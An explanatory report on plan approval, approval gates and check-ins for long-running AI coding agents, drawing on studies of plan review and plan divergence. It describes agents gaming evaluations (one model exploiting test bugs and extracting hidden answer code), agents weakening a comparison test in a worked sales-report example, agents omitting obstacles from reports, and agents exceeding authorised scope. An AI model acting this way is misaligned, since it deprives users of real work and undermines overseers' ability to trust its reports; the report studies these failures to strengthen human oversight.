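# Plan approval and staged human checkpoints in long AI agent tasks

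## Long agent runs and how their goals get replaced

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. People now give agents work that lasts for hours, during which an agent can replace its assigned goal with an easier one. With plan approval and staged checkpoints, a person approves the plan before the agent starts, approves certain steps before they happen, or checks progress during the work. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from coding agents and small user studies, so applying it to other kinds of work requires some caution.

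### How an agent works

An agent acts on its environment through tool calls, such as reading a file, running a test, or submitting a form. The model writes each call as text, and the software around it executes the call and returns the result. The model then writes the next call, and the loop continues until it stops calling tools and writes a final report. A run is everything from the initial request to that report.

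The harness is the software around the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word for the whole layer that connects a model's output to the outside world, including its permissions, memory and records. The harness matters for oversight because a model can only propose a tool call, while the harness can execute the call, block it, or hold it until somebody decides. The harness can also keep a trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and their results. A trace differs from a self-report, which is the agent's own account of what it has done. The model writes the self-report and can leave things out.

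### How long runs last

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The figure measures task difficulty, though readers often mistake it for the time an agent spends running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

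METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to The Information's account of it, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a model works five times faster than a person, a 40-hour task becomes a run of about eight hours. Many runs are much shorter. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, against 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both numbers come from simulations of response time.

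METR's earlier suite for measuring time horizons consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

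The exact length of a model's time horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

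Records from real workplaces are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The tasks must be much shorter if agents are to be more reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after his own upward adjustment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. People can therefore give agents several hours of work, but they can't assume the results will be correct.

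### Goal substitution

A run can go wrong through goal substitution, in which the agent pursues an easier or different goal than the one the person meant, often while still appearing to do the task. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require an intention to deceive, which a reviewer could rarely establish.

Goal substitution differs from an honest mistake, in which the agent aims at the right goal but gets a step wrong, for instance by writing a database query that counts refunds twice. It also differs from a harmful action, which damages something, such as deleting a table that another team needs. An agent can take a harmful action while pursuing exactly the goal the person had in mind. Tests catch many mistakes, and a destructive command often stands out in a trace. With a substituted goal, every step can look competent and the tests can pass, so the fault shows only when somebody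 compares the work with the purpose of the request. An agent that settles on the convenient reading of a vague request has done something between a mistake and a substitution.

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026. In some runs, Sol pursued a passing score instead of the working solution METR wanted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

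METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which puts Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because that leaves no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Even so, someone who checked only whether the submissions passed would have estimated a time horizon more than twenty times longer than someone who also checked how they passed.

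Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in a public model on the harness it used, but it does not measure how often Sol cheats in everyday work. METR thinks a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats. METR was not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

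Later models look better on at least one related test. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Without production safeguards, Sol exceeded the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the developer's own test, and it measures only overreach, so it doesn't cover an agent that swaps in an easier goal while staying within its authorised scope. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has great trouble working out what the user wanted and that mission creep is common, though this is a commentator's impression and not a measured rate.

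### An example: the nightly sales report

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that takes 50 minutes to build its sales report. An engineer asks an agent to get the job under 10 minutes without changing any of the figures, and then to deploy the new version to production, the company's live system. A test compares the new output with the old and fails if any figure differs. The agent's run takes about four hours.

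The intended way to do this is to find out which parts of the job are slow and rewrite them so that they give the same results faster. That may turn out to be difficult. Several easier goals would also bring the time down, or make a bad rewrite look acceptable:

- sampling the data, so that the job computes its totals from a fraction of the transactions and scales them up. Large totals come out close, and small shops and rare products come out wrong;
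- serving yesterday's cached figures, which takes seconds and gives numbers that look entirely plausible because they were right a day ago;
- loosening the comparison test so that it accepts differences of a few per cent, after which a rewrite that changes the figures can pass;
- dropping a slow region from the report. Every remaining regional figure is exact, and only the gap and the grand total give it away.

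In a final message about the sampled version, the agent could truthfully report a run time of eight minutes. If the comparison test were loosened, the agent could also truthfully report that all tests pass.

### Why review at the end is weak

An agent can replace its assigned goal while it plans, works or reports, and an engineer who checks only the finished job finds out late in every case. If the agent switched to sampling 20 minutes into a four-hour run, the remaining 220 minutes of tuning and testing depend on that choice, and most of that work must be discarded.

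How much work a mistake ruins depends on how much the steps rely on each other. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the amount of work in a task from its dependency depth, the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage needs the one before. A hundred independent renames are a lot of work with very little depth, and a mistake in one affects only that rename. The sales job has more depth because the agent tunes and tests what it has already built.

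Long runs also give errors more chances to occur. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent repairs. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Faulty early work can also make later work worse. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software issues arranged in 100 chains, where agents solved an average of 58.9% of bugs when each bug started from correct code, but 36.5% when the agents inherited their own earlier changes. This comparison includes the effects of bad earlier work whatever its cause. Peng and colleagues offer losing track of the original goal as one explanation for this kind of decline, along with distraction by long records and failure to recover from an early mistake.

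Some effects of a run cannot be undone. The engineer can restore the old version of the sales job in minutes, but managers may already have ordered stock based on the wrong figures. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint records consent too late if it comes after a payment, a sent message or a changed record.

The evidence a reviewer has at the end of a run is often poor too. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a short summary of many steps can hide the decisive one, and that the system that did the work may also write its justification. OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that need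 substantial human correction. A full trace would help, but someone would have to read through four hours of work. Users also dislike having only a final confirmation.

### Three kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is any point in a run where work goes to a reviewer, a person who can approve, change or stop it. A model in the same role is an automated reviewer. Little public writing on agents covers where checkpoints should go. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 papers and other public documents and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 and checkpoint placement in 6. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and undisclosed controls may exist, so the count describes what developers and researchers publish and is weak evidence of what they build.

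Plan approval is a checkpoint before execution. The agent studies the task and writes a plan listing the steps, and perhaps the files it will change and the tests it will run. The reviewer can accept, edit or reject the plan. If the plan for the sales job includes estimating regional totals from a sample, the engineer can remove that step before the agent builds on it. But the engineer cannot see a shortcut that the plan omits, or one that the agent adopts two hours later.

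With an approval gate, the harness holds every action of a certain kind until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees what the agent proposes to do, for example a deployment command and the changes it would put live, and can allow or refuse it. The finest-grained gate is the permission prompt, which asks for approval of a single tool call. On the sales job, a gate on deployment would keep wrong figures from reaching the managers even if the previous four hours had gone badly. A gate on edits to the comparison test would show the engineer a loosened tolerance before it took effect.

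A check-in is a review of progress during a run. It can come at a set time, at a milestone such as the first rewritten query, or on a trigger such as a sudden drop in the job's running time. The reviewer looks at the agent's self-report, the trace, interim results or a mix of these, and can let the run continue, redirect it or stop it. An engineer who compared one small shop's totals in the sales job with the old report after an hour could catch the sampling with three hours of the run left.

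## Approving a plan before the work starts

Several coding agents offer plan approval through a built-in plan mode. A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the work starts, but that is also when the agent and the reviewer have the least information about the task.

### How a plan mode works

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and CoCo Desktop, from the data company Snowflake, take the user through much the same steps. The details below come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

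The user can turn on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut in either product. In CoCo Desktop, the agent can also propose it, for instance when a task has several valid approaches or ambiguous requirements, and the user accepts or declines. The agent does not propose it for simple fixes or for tasks with clear, specific instructions. The sales job could easily count as a task with clear instructions, since the engineer gave a time limit and a condition, so an engineer who wants a plan should ask for one.

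The agent then explores by reading files, searching the code and running commands that only inspect things. In CoCo Desktop it can also run read-only database queries. On the sales job, the agent could count the transactions and study the slow queries, but it couldn't run a build or install anything, so it would write its plan without having tried the new version. An agent may have the most reason to swap its goal after its intended approach has failed, which hasn't happened at this stage.

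During exploration, the agent can ask the engineer questions, such as whether the new figures must match the old ones to the penny or whether every region has to appear in the report. Each answer takes the engineer a minute and settles something the agent would otherwise decide for itself.

Next the agent writes the plan, which both products save as a text file. Claude Code shows the plan to the user, who can approve it or keep the agent in plan mode and explain what to change. A user who approves the plan can either let the agent continue in auto mode, where an automated reviewer checks its actions, or review each edit by hand. Before choosing, the user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. In CoCo Desktop, the user edits the plan file and then presses a Build button.

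Once the user approves a plan, CoCo Desktop gives the agent the plan file, lifts the restrictions and marks each step as the agent completes it. The user can pause the work and resume it later from the last completed step. In Claude Code, the approval option the user chooses also determines how much supervision follows. If the user started the session with permission to bypass all checks, the first option approves the plan and turns off further prompts for the session, so a single keystroke can remove most supervision of the work.

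### What the harness enforces

A plan mode can keep an agent from starting early either by blocking actions in the harness or by instructing the model not to take them. An instruction works only if the model follows it, so it is weak protection against an agent that has already misread what the user wants.

In December 2025, Claude Code's plan mode relied mostly on instructions to keep the model from editing files, according to Ronacher's *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). When the user switched it on, the harness inserted a message telling the model to edit only the plan file, and it repeated reminders as the session went on. The file-editing tools stayed available, and the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only but found no such enforcement, so nothing in plan mode itself would have stopped a model that ignored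 the message from editing the sales job.

The inserted message also set out four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review the design and write the final plan. In the review phase, the model had to check that its plan matched the user's original request. This check can catch a detail the model forgot, but if the model misunderstood the request, it is likely to check the plan against the same misunderstanding.

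The approval screen was different because the harness produced it. Ronacher points out that a user can get a similar plan by asking for one in ordinary words, but cannot easily bring up that screen without plan mode. He himself had the agent ask him questions, answered them in an editor and revised a plan file until he was reasonably happy with it. He felt more in control with a file he could see and change.

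According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Because an agent can also change files through shell commands, Claude Code either sends shell commands run during planning to the automated reviewer or asks the user about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. None of this applies to sessions in which the user has made the bypass setting available, where whether the agent holds off on edits again depends largely on its instructions.

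The coding assistant Continue takes a simpler approach. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, its plan mode removes the tools for editing files and running terminal commands but leaves every MCP tool available. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of connecting an agent to outside services, some of which can send messages or change records. A team that relies on such a plan mode should check what its connected tools can do.

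### What a reviewable plan contains

A plan needs to be detailed enough for a reviewer to picture the finished work and short enough to read properly. CoCo Desktop's plans contain the findings from exploration, typically three to eight ordered steps, a way to verify the result, and the three to five most important files. The Claude Code instructions that Ronacher examined asked for a plan that the user could scan quickly and that included only the recommended approach. Leaving out the alternatives saves reading time, but the user can't see the options that the agent considered and dropped. On the sales job, the engineer might learn a lot from a sentence explaining why the agent decided against an exact rewrite.

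Real plans are often longer than this. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files in ten of them. The files averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. Fifty-four of the plans had a section on implementation steps, 46 had one on the files or locations involved, and 40 had one on testing and validation. Abubakar and colleagues propose these three as the minimum for a usable plan: what the agent should do, where, and how to tell whether it has finished.

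Only 21 of the 85 files had a section on design constraints and decisions, the category that includes boundaries the agent must respect, though some of the others may have mentioned constraints elsewhere. This section is the most useful part of a plan for catching an agent that has substituted an easier goal, because the easier goal usually breaks a condition in the request. The sample is narrow, since one project supplied 66 of the files and most developers probably never publish their plans.

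A plan can contain all three of the recommended parts and still serve the wrong goal. For the sales job, the agent might write:

> **Goal:** cut the nightly sales report from 50 minutes to under 10 with the same figures, then deploy it.
>
> **Files:** the query that builds the totals, the regional summary script, the comparison test.
>
> 1. Time each query and find the slowest.
> 2. Replace the separate query for each shop with one query that groups sales by shop.
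> 3. Load exchange rates once per run instead of once per transaction.
> 4. Update the comparison test to accept differences of up to 2%, to avoid false failures from rounding.
> 5. Run the old and new versions on last week's data and compare their results with the test.
> 6. Deploy the new version once the test passes.

Line 4 reveals the substitution. The reason given there is half true, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change a total, but the difference might be a penny. For a region with £1 million in sales, 2% is £20,000. Under the looser test, the agent could drop a small shop or estimate a total and still pass step 5, and step 6 would then show the managers the result.

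The engineer could change the tolerance to a penny and approve the rest. If the engineer misses the line, approval makes matters worse in one respect, because it gives the agent permission to weaken the test. A later reviewer who compares the work with the approved plan would find that they match.

The line is also easy to miss because it looks like maintenance. An engineer would naturally read steps 2 and 3 with most interest, because the technical work happens there. But the condition that the figures must not change depends on the test, so a reviewer looking for a substituted goal should start with how the agent proposes to prove it has succeeded.

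### Why a rejected plan is not a caught error

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission prompts.

That is plausible, because a plan arrives once or a few times in a task and describes the work in ordinary language, while a busy session can produce dozens of prompts about single commands. But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. Most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic published the figures in a post where it argues for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

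The 39% is an even weaker measure of how many bad plans users catch. In Claude Code, users ordinarily ask for any change to a plan by telling the agent to keep planning. A user may prefer another software library, remember a requirement the original request left out, or want more detail. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the reasons. If a user sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version, that one task could add two rejections to the count even if the agent never pursued the wrong goal. A user who corrects an error in the text editor and then approves the plan has caught a mistake without adding a rejection.

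Suppose 10 out of 100 plans contain a substituted goal and users reject 39. They may have rejected all 10 bad plans and 29 sound ones, or rejected 39 sound plans and approved every bad one. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, but the detection probability (the chance that a reviewer notices an existing error at a given checkpoint) is 100% in the first and zero in the second. To estimate detection probability, researchers need plans whose flaws they already know. Anthropic has run such a test on permission prompts, using planted dangerous commands, but its post doesn't include one for plans.

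Someone who is careful in one kind of review may not be careful in another. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who read agents' code carefully were about as likely as others to approve agents' actions without careful review.

### Staged approval at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian tried staged approval with its own engineers in 2024, using much weaker models than those now available. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, HULA, which Atlassian built into Jira, its software for tracking work.

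An engineer began by choosing a Jira issue, a written description of a task such as fixing a bug. One model proposed the files to change, and the engineer could correct the list. The model then wrote a plan for each file, which the engineer could edit, regenerate with further instructions or approve. After approval, a second model wrote the code and revised it until the code passed automatic checks or the model reached a limit on attempts. The engineer reviewed the code and, if satisfied, opened a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main codebase after colleagues review them.

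Over two months, engineers used HULA on 663 issues:

| Stage reached | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merged the changes | 56 | 59% |

About one approved plan in eight led to merged code. The largest drop came after engineers saw the code, when they went ahead with only a quarter of the results. Some of the plans behind the rejected code may have been good, since a weak model can write bad code from a sound plan. But with so few plans leading to merged code, an approved plan is not a reliable sign that the work will be acceptable.

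Engineers had mixed opinions of the plans. Atlassian surveyed 109 of them, and its *Introducing HULA* reports that 62% agreed that HULA had identified the right files, while 36% felt that the plan matched the approach they would have taken. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues add that 41% thought the plan aligned accurately with the issue. These figures seem low given the 82% approval rate. The two may not conflict, because the survey asked about general experience rather than particular plans, and engineers could also improve a plan before approving it. Engineers may also have approved plans more readily because they would soon see the code and could reject it then. If so, adding a later checkpoint can make people less strict at an earlier one.

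HULA's planner also missed files that needed changing. In a test without human help, it found an average of 86% of these files on a public benchmark of software issues, but only 30% on 369 past issues from Atlassian. The engineers' approvals came from a different set of issues, but the result still points to a general difficulty with plan review. Anyone can check whether the listed files look relevant, but noticing a missing file requires knowing the code.

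The 82% is not directly comparable with the 61% of plans that Claude Code users accept. The HULA figure counts issues whose plan an engineer approved, possibly after several revisions. Anthropic's figure appears to count each plan that a user sees.

### How well people judge flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran an experiment with plans whose flaws they knew, something field data cannot replace. They analysed results from 248 people recruited online, each of whom worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the results are evidence about the people who reviewed the plans, not about what agents can do today.

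The experiment had a 2 by 2 design, with 60 to 64 people in each group. Some participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it unchanged. Within each of these conditions, some participants could approve or change every action during execution. For the rest, the agent carried out the plan automatically. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

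Three tasks came with correct plans: setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The other three had flawed ones:

- **Currency exchange.** The user wanted to buy euros and also to sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second. The participant had to split the step.
- **Credit card payment.** The plan lacked a step to look up the full card number from its last five digits.
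- **Television repair.** The plan ended with an unnecessary step that matched none of the agent's tools. In the example run that He and colleagues print, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted a "yes" as right only if the plan deserved the top grade on their five-point scale. Between 3% and 27% of participants judged the flawed plans correctly, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75–97% for the correct plans.

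Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones and between 81% and 97% trusted the correct ones, so their answers gave almost no indication of which plans were flawed. Their high trust in the correct plans mostly reflects a habit of saying yes rather than skill at recognising a good plan.

The scoring was harsh in places. It counted the credit card plan as flawed, but the agent still reached a correct result for 78% of participants in the fully automatic group, so trusting the plan was fairly reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it never produced a correct result unedited, yet 80–89% of the participants who had to use it as written trusted it.

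#### Editing and its effects

When people could edit plans, average plan quality fell from 3.8 out of 5 to 3.6–3.7. Of the 121 people who could make changes, 104 edited at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Quality dropped on all three correct plans and on the television repair, and stayed about the same on the credit card payment. On the alarm task, the agent set the alarms correctly for 89–95% of people who left the plan alone, but for 75–82% of those who could change it.

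The currency plan was the exception, with its quality rising from 2.0 to 2.3–2.4 and its share of correct results from zero to 10–13%. Editing can therefore repair a plan that would otherwise certainly fail, though most participants still missed the fault. Someone who edits a sound plan without fully understanding it has more to lose than to gain. For instance, an engineer who shortened the sales plan by deleting step 5 would remove the only comparison with the old report.

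Better plans led to better results. The agent completed tasks correctly 1.8% of the time with low-quality plans, 59% with medium ones and 66.7% with high-quality ones. The currency task lowered the first figure a good deal because the flaw in its plan guaranteed failure, so the jump from 1.8% to 59% partly reflects a difference between tasks. Even with a plan that He and colleagues considered perfect, the agent failed a third of the time, which shows the limit of plan approval with this agent. In nearly half of those failures it got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly half it produced no valid action.

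For the trip to Japan, for example, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent executed the plan automatically, 3–6% of participants ended up with the right trip, compared with 22–23% of those who could step in during execution. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, because the agent made it later, during execution. He and colleagues concluded that involvement in execution helped more consistently than involvement in planning, although neither reliably improved results across all the tasks.

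#### Workload and confidence

Participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Those who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Taking part in execution affected participants' ratings of effort and of their own performance. People who took part in both stages needed longer, and He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes on top of the expected half hour.

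Participants who could edit plans trusted their own planning less than the fully automatic group did, but they were no more accurate. All four groups judged only about half of the plans correctly. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple had clearly needed another look. Another complained that the plans were far too detailed.

#### What carries over to coding agents

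Unlike an engineer reviewing a plan for the sales job, these participants were working on tasks somebody else had set, with little at stake, and most had no special knowledge to draw on. An engineer who maintains the report knows what each part is for and will deal with the consequences of a mistake. That should help, though Atlassian's experience suggests that professionals also approve plans they have doubts about. The experiment also can't separate the effects of flawed plans from those of risky tasks, because all three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier.

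The three flaws were missing, merged or unnecessary steps, and all the plans still aimed at what the user wanted. A substituted goal might be easier to spot. Anyone who rereads the request for the sales job can see that a 2% tolerance contradicts it, whereas participants had to remember how the agent turned steps into actions to fix the currency plan. But a substituted goal might also be harder to spot, because the agent can give a plausible reason for the change, as it did with rounding.

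Newer research hasn't settled the matter. Abubakar and colleagues studied what plans contain, not whether reviewing them improved the work, and they call the effect of plans on outcomes the most pressing open question. They suggest comparing how quickly developers merge code changes made with and without a plan, and how often developers later undo those changes. That would test whether planning helps, but a change that served a substituted goal would still count as a success if nobody noticed the substitution.

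## How far agents follow the approved plan and report departures from it

A reviewer who has approved a plan cannot assume that the agent will carry it out. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe the plans that programming agents work from as advisory, because the model reads the plan but nothing forces its next action to match. They think the plan's influence also weakens during a longer run, as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate alongside it.

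If a Claude Code user approves a plan and chooses to accept edits automatically, the agent can also edit files that the plan never mentioned. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan "is not blanket permission for any method". That is a sensible way to think about approval, but switching to automatic acceptance doesn't enforce it.

### Measuring departures from a plan

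Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measure departures with plan divergence, the share of planned steps that do not appear, in the planned order, in the trace:

> plan divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, |P| is its number of steps, and L is the trace. LCS(P, L) is the length of their longest common subsequence, meaning the largest number of planned steps that occur in the trace in the same order, even with other actions in between. The result is 0 if the agent carried out every step in order and 1 if it carried out none.

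Take the six-step plan for the sales job, after the engineer has changed the tolerance in step 4 from 2% to a penny. The agent is to (1) time the queries, (2) combine the shop queries, (3) load exchange rates once, (4) update the comparison test, (5) compare the old and new results, and (6) deploy. Three possible runs would score as follows:

| What the agent does | Trace | LCS | Plan divergence |
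|---|---|---|---|
| Skips step 3 after finding that exchange rates load in a second | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 |
| Skips step 3 and deploys before comparing the results | 1, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 4 | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 |
| Completes steps 1 to 5, finds that the job still takes 14 minutes, adds sampling and deploys | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, sampling, 6 | 6 | 1 − 6/6 = 0 |

The run with sampling gets a perfect score because the formula ignores extra actions, yet it is the run in which the managers are certain to receive estimated figures. The comparison can't detect the estimates because it ran before the agent added the sampling. Skipping step 3, by contrast, did no harm. A low divergence means that the agent did the planned steps, but it may also have done other things.

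### Divergence in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied the measure to SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The traces contain 355,942 tool calls. Only 2,646 sessions had both a recoverable trace and a recoverable plan, so the divergence figures cover only those. Mean divergence was 0.357 and the median was 0.333, about the same as in the run that skipped a step and deployed too early. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

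In this study, a plan is whatever the agent said it would do, either in a task list or in a passing remark about reading one file and then changing another. Nobody had necessarily approved these plans. Agents may follow a plan more closely when a person has edited and accepted it, but the study can't show whether they do.

The measurement is also coarse, because the researchers sorted every planned step and tool call into six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and everything else. In the sales job, combining the queries and sampling the data both count as writing, so an agent that did one instead of the other would show no divergence.

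Other errors raise the 0.357 figure. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose, and when the researchers checked 50 passages by hand, 33 of the 171 extracted steps were not in the text. An invented step that the agent never carried out counts as a departure. The extraction still scored 0.814 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, above the 0.75 threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also pooled task lists with prose plans, which overlapped only weakly, and they note that either source alone would have given different values. The figure is good evidence that departures are common, but only a rough estimate of how much of a plan agents drop.

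Divergence did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

### Compliance and success on benchmarks

Liu and colleagues had more control because they gave every agent the same plan. The plan was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a harness gives a model, so again no user had approved it. It had four phases for fixing a software issue: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

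They ran a research harness called SWE-agent with four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind today's best. The agents worked on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and on a small part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. With eight versions of the plan, including having none at all, this came to 21,120 runs. Three measures capture how well a trace matches the plan, and each has a maximum of 1:

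- Plan phase compliance is the share of planned phases that appear in the trace. An agent that navigates, patches and submits its work has skipped two phases out of four and scores 0.5.
- Plan order compliance is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. An agent that tries to reproduce the bug before navigating, and does the rest in order, scores 3/4.
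- Plan phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and trace combined. If the agent adds one unplanned kind of work, such as running the project's existing tests, it scores 4/5.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Fidelity captures some of the extra work that plan divergence does not measure. It would still not detect the sampling in the sales job, because writing a sampled query counts as patching, which the plan already includes.

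DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely of the models. Devstral-small went through its phases in order but added a lot of other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the issue was easy. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often omitted or reordered phases.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13% on average. This result covers only 31 issues because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could solve. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching, without reaching validation. If agents behave this way elsewhere, they will tend to skip the checking steps on hard tasks, where reviewers most want them.

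Successful runs complied with the plan significantly more than failed runs for only two of the four models, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). The link was weak for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) and reversed for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), and chance could explain either result. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder issues, which may be why its failed runs complied more.

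Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect than comparing successful runs with failed ones. All four models solved fewer issues when the researchers removed the plan and did better when the harness repeated it every five steps. A plan with a phase missing could be worse than no plan.

### Adaptation or loss

These departures can be read as good sense, since an agent should change course as it learns more about the task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect their results to the work of Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as resources and are not controlled by them. On several issues that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug led a model to write a faulty test and then repeatedly patch the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped that phase and fixed the bug. They conclude that strict compliance is "neither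 necessary nor always beneficial". *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which uses the same three measures, attributes some departures to useful additions, such as tests that the plan did not include.

The other reading is that the agent did something the reviewer had not approved. The benefit of reminders gives this some support, since repeating the plan should not have helped if agents left it only for good reasons. But reminders clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so they may have helped the other models in another way, such as by keeping them on the task.

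The odds ratio of 1.00 is weaker support for adaptation than it appears, because a later change to the code is a poor sign that the agent had the wrong goal. Developers change working code for many reasons, and they don't correct a substituted goal they haven't noticed. Sorting actions into six broad types would also miss many of the departures that matter.

The two readings apply to different parts of a plan. A plan describes methods, such as combining the shop queries, and sets conditions, such as keeping the figures the same. The evidence that agents adapt sensibly is about methods, mainly whether and when to write a test. Neither study measured how often agents break a condition a person set. An engineer can reasonably let the agent change its methods without asking, but has no comparable evidence for letting it change the conditions.

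A plan also needs to state explicitly what the agent must not do. When Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often carried it out anyway, apparently from habits learned in training. An engineer who removes a sampling step from a plan should add a sentence forbidding sampling.

### What the agent's report leaves out

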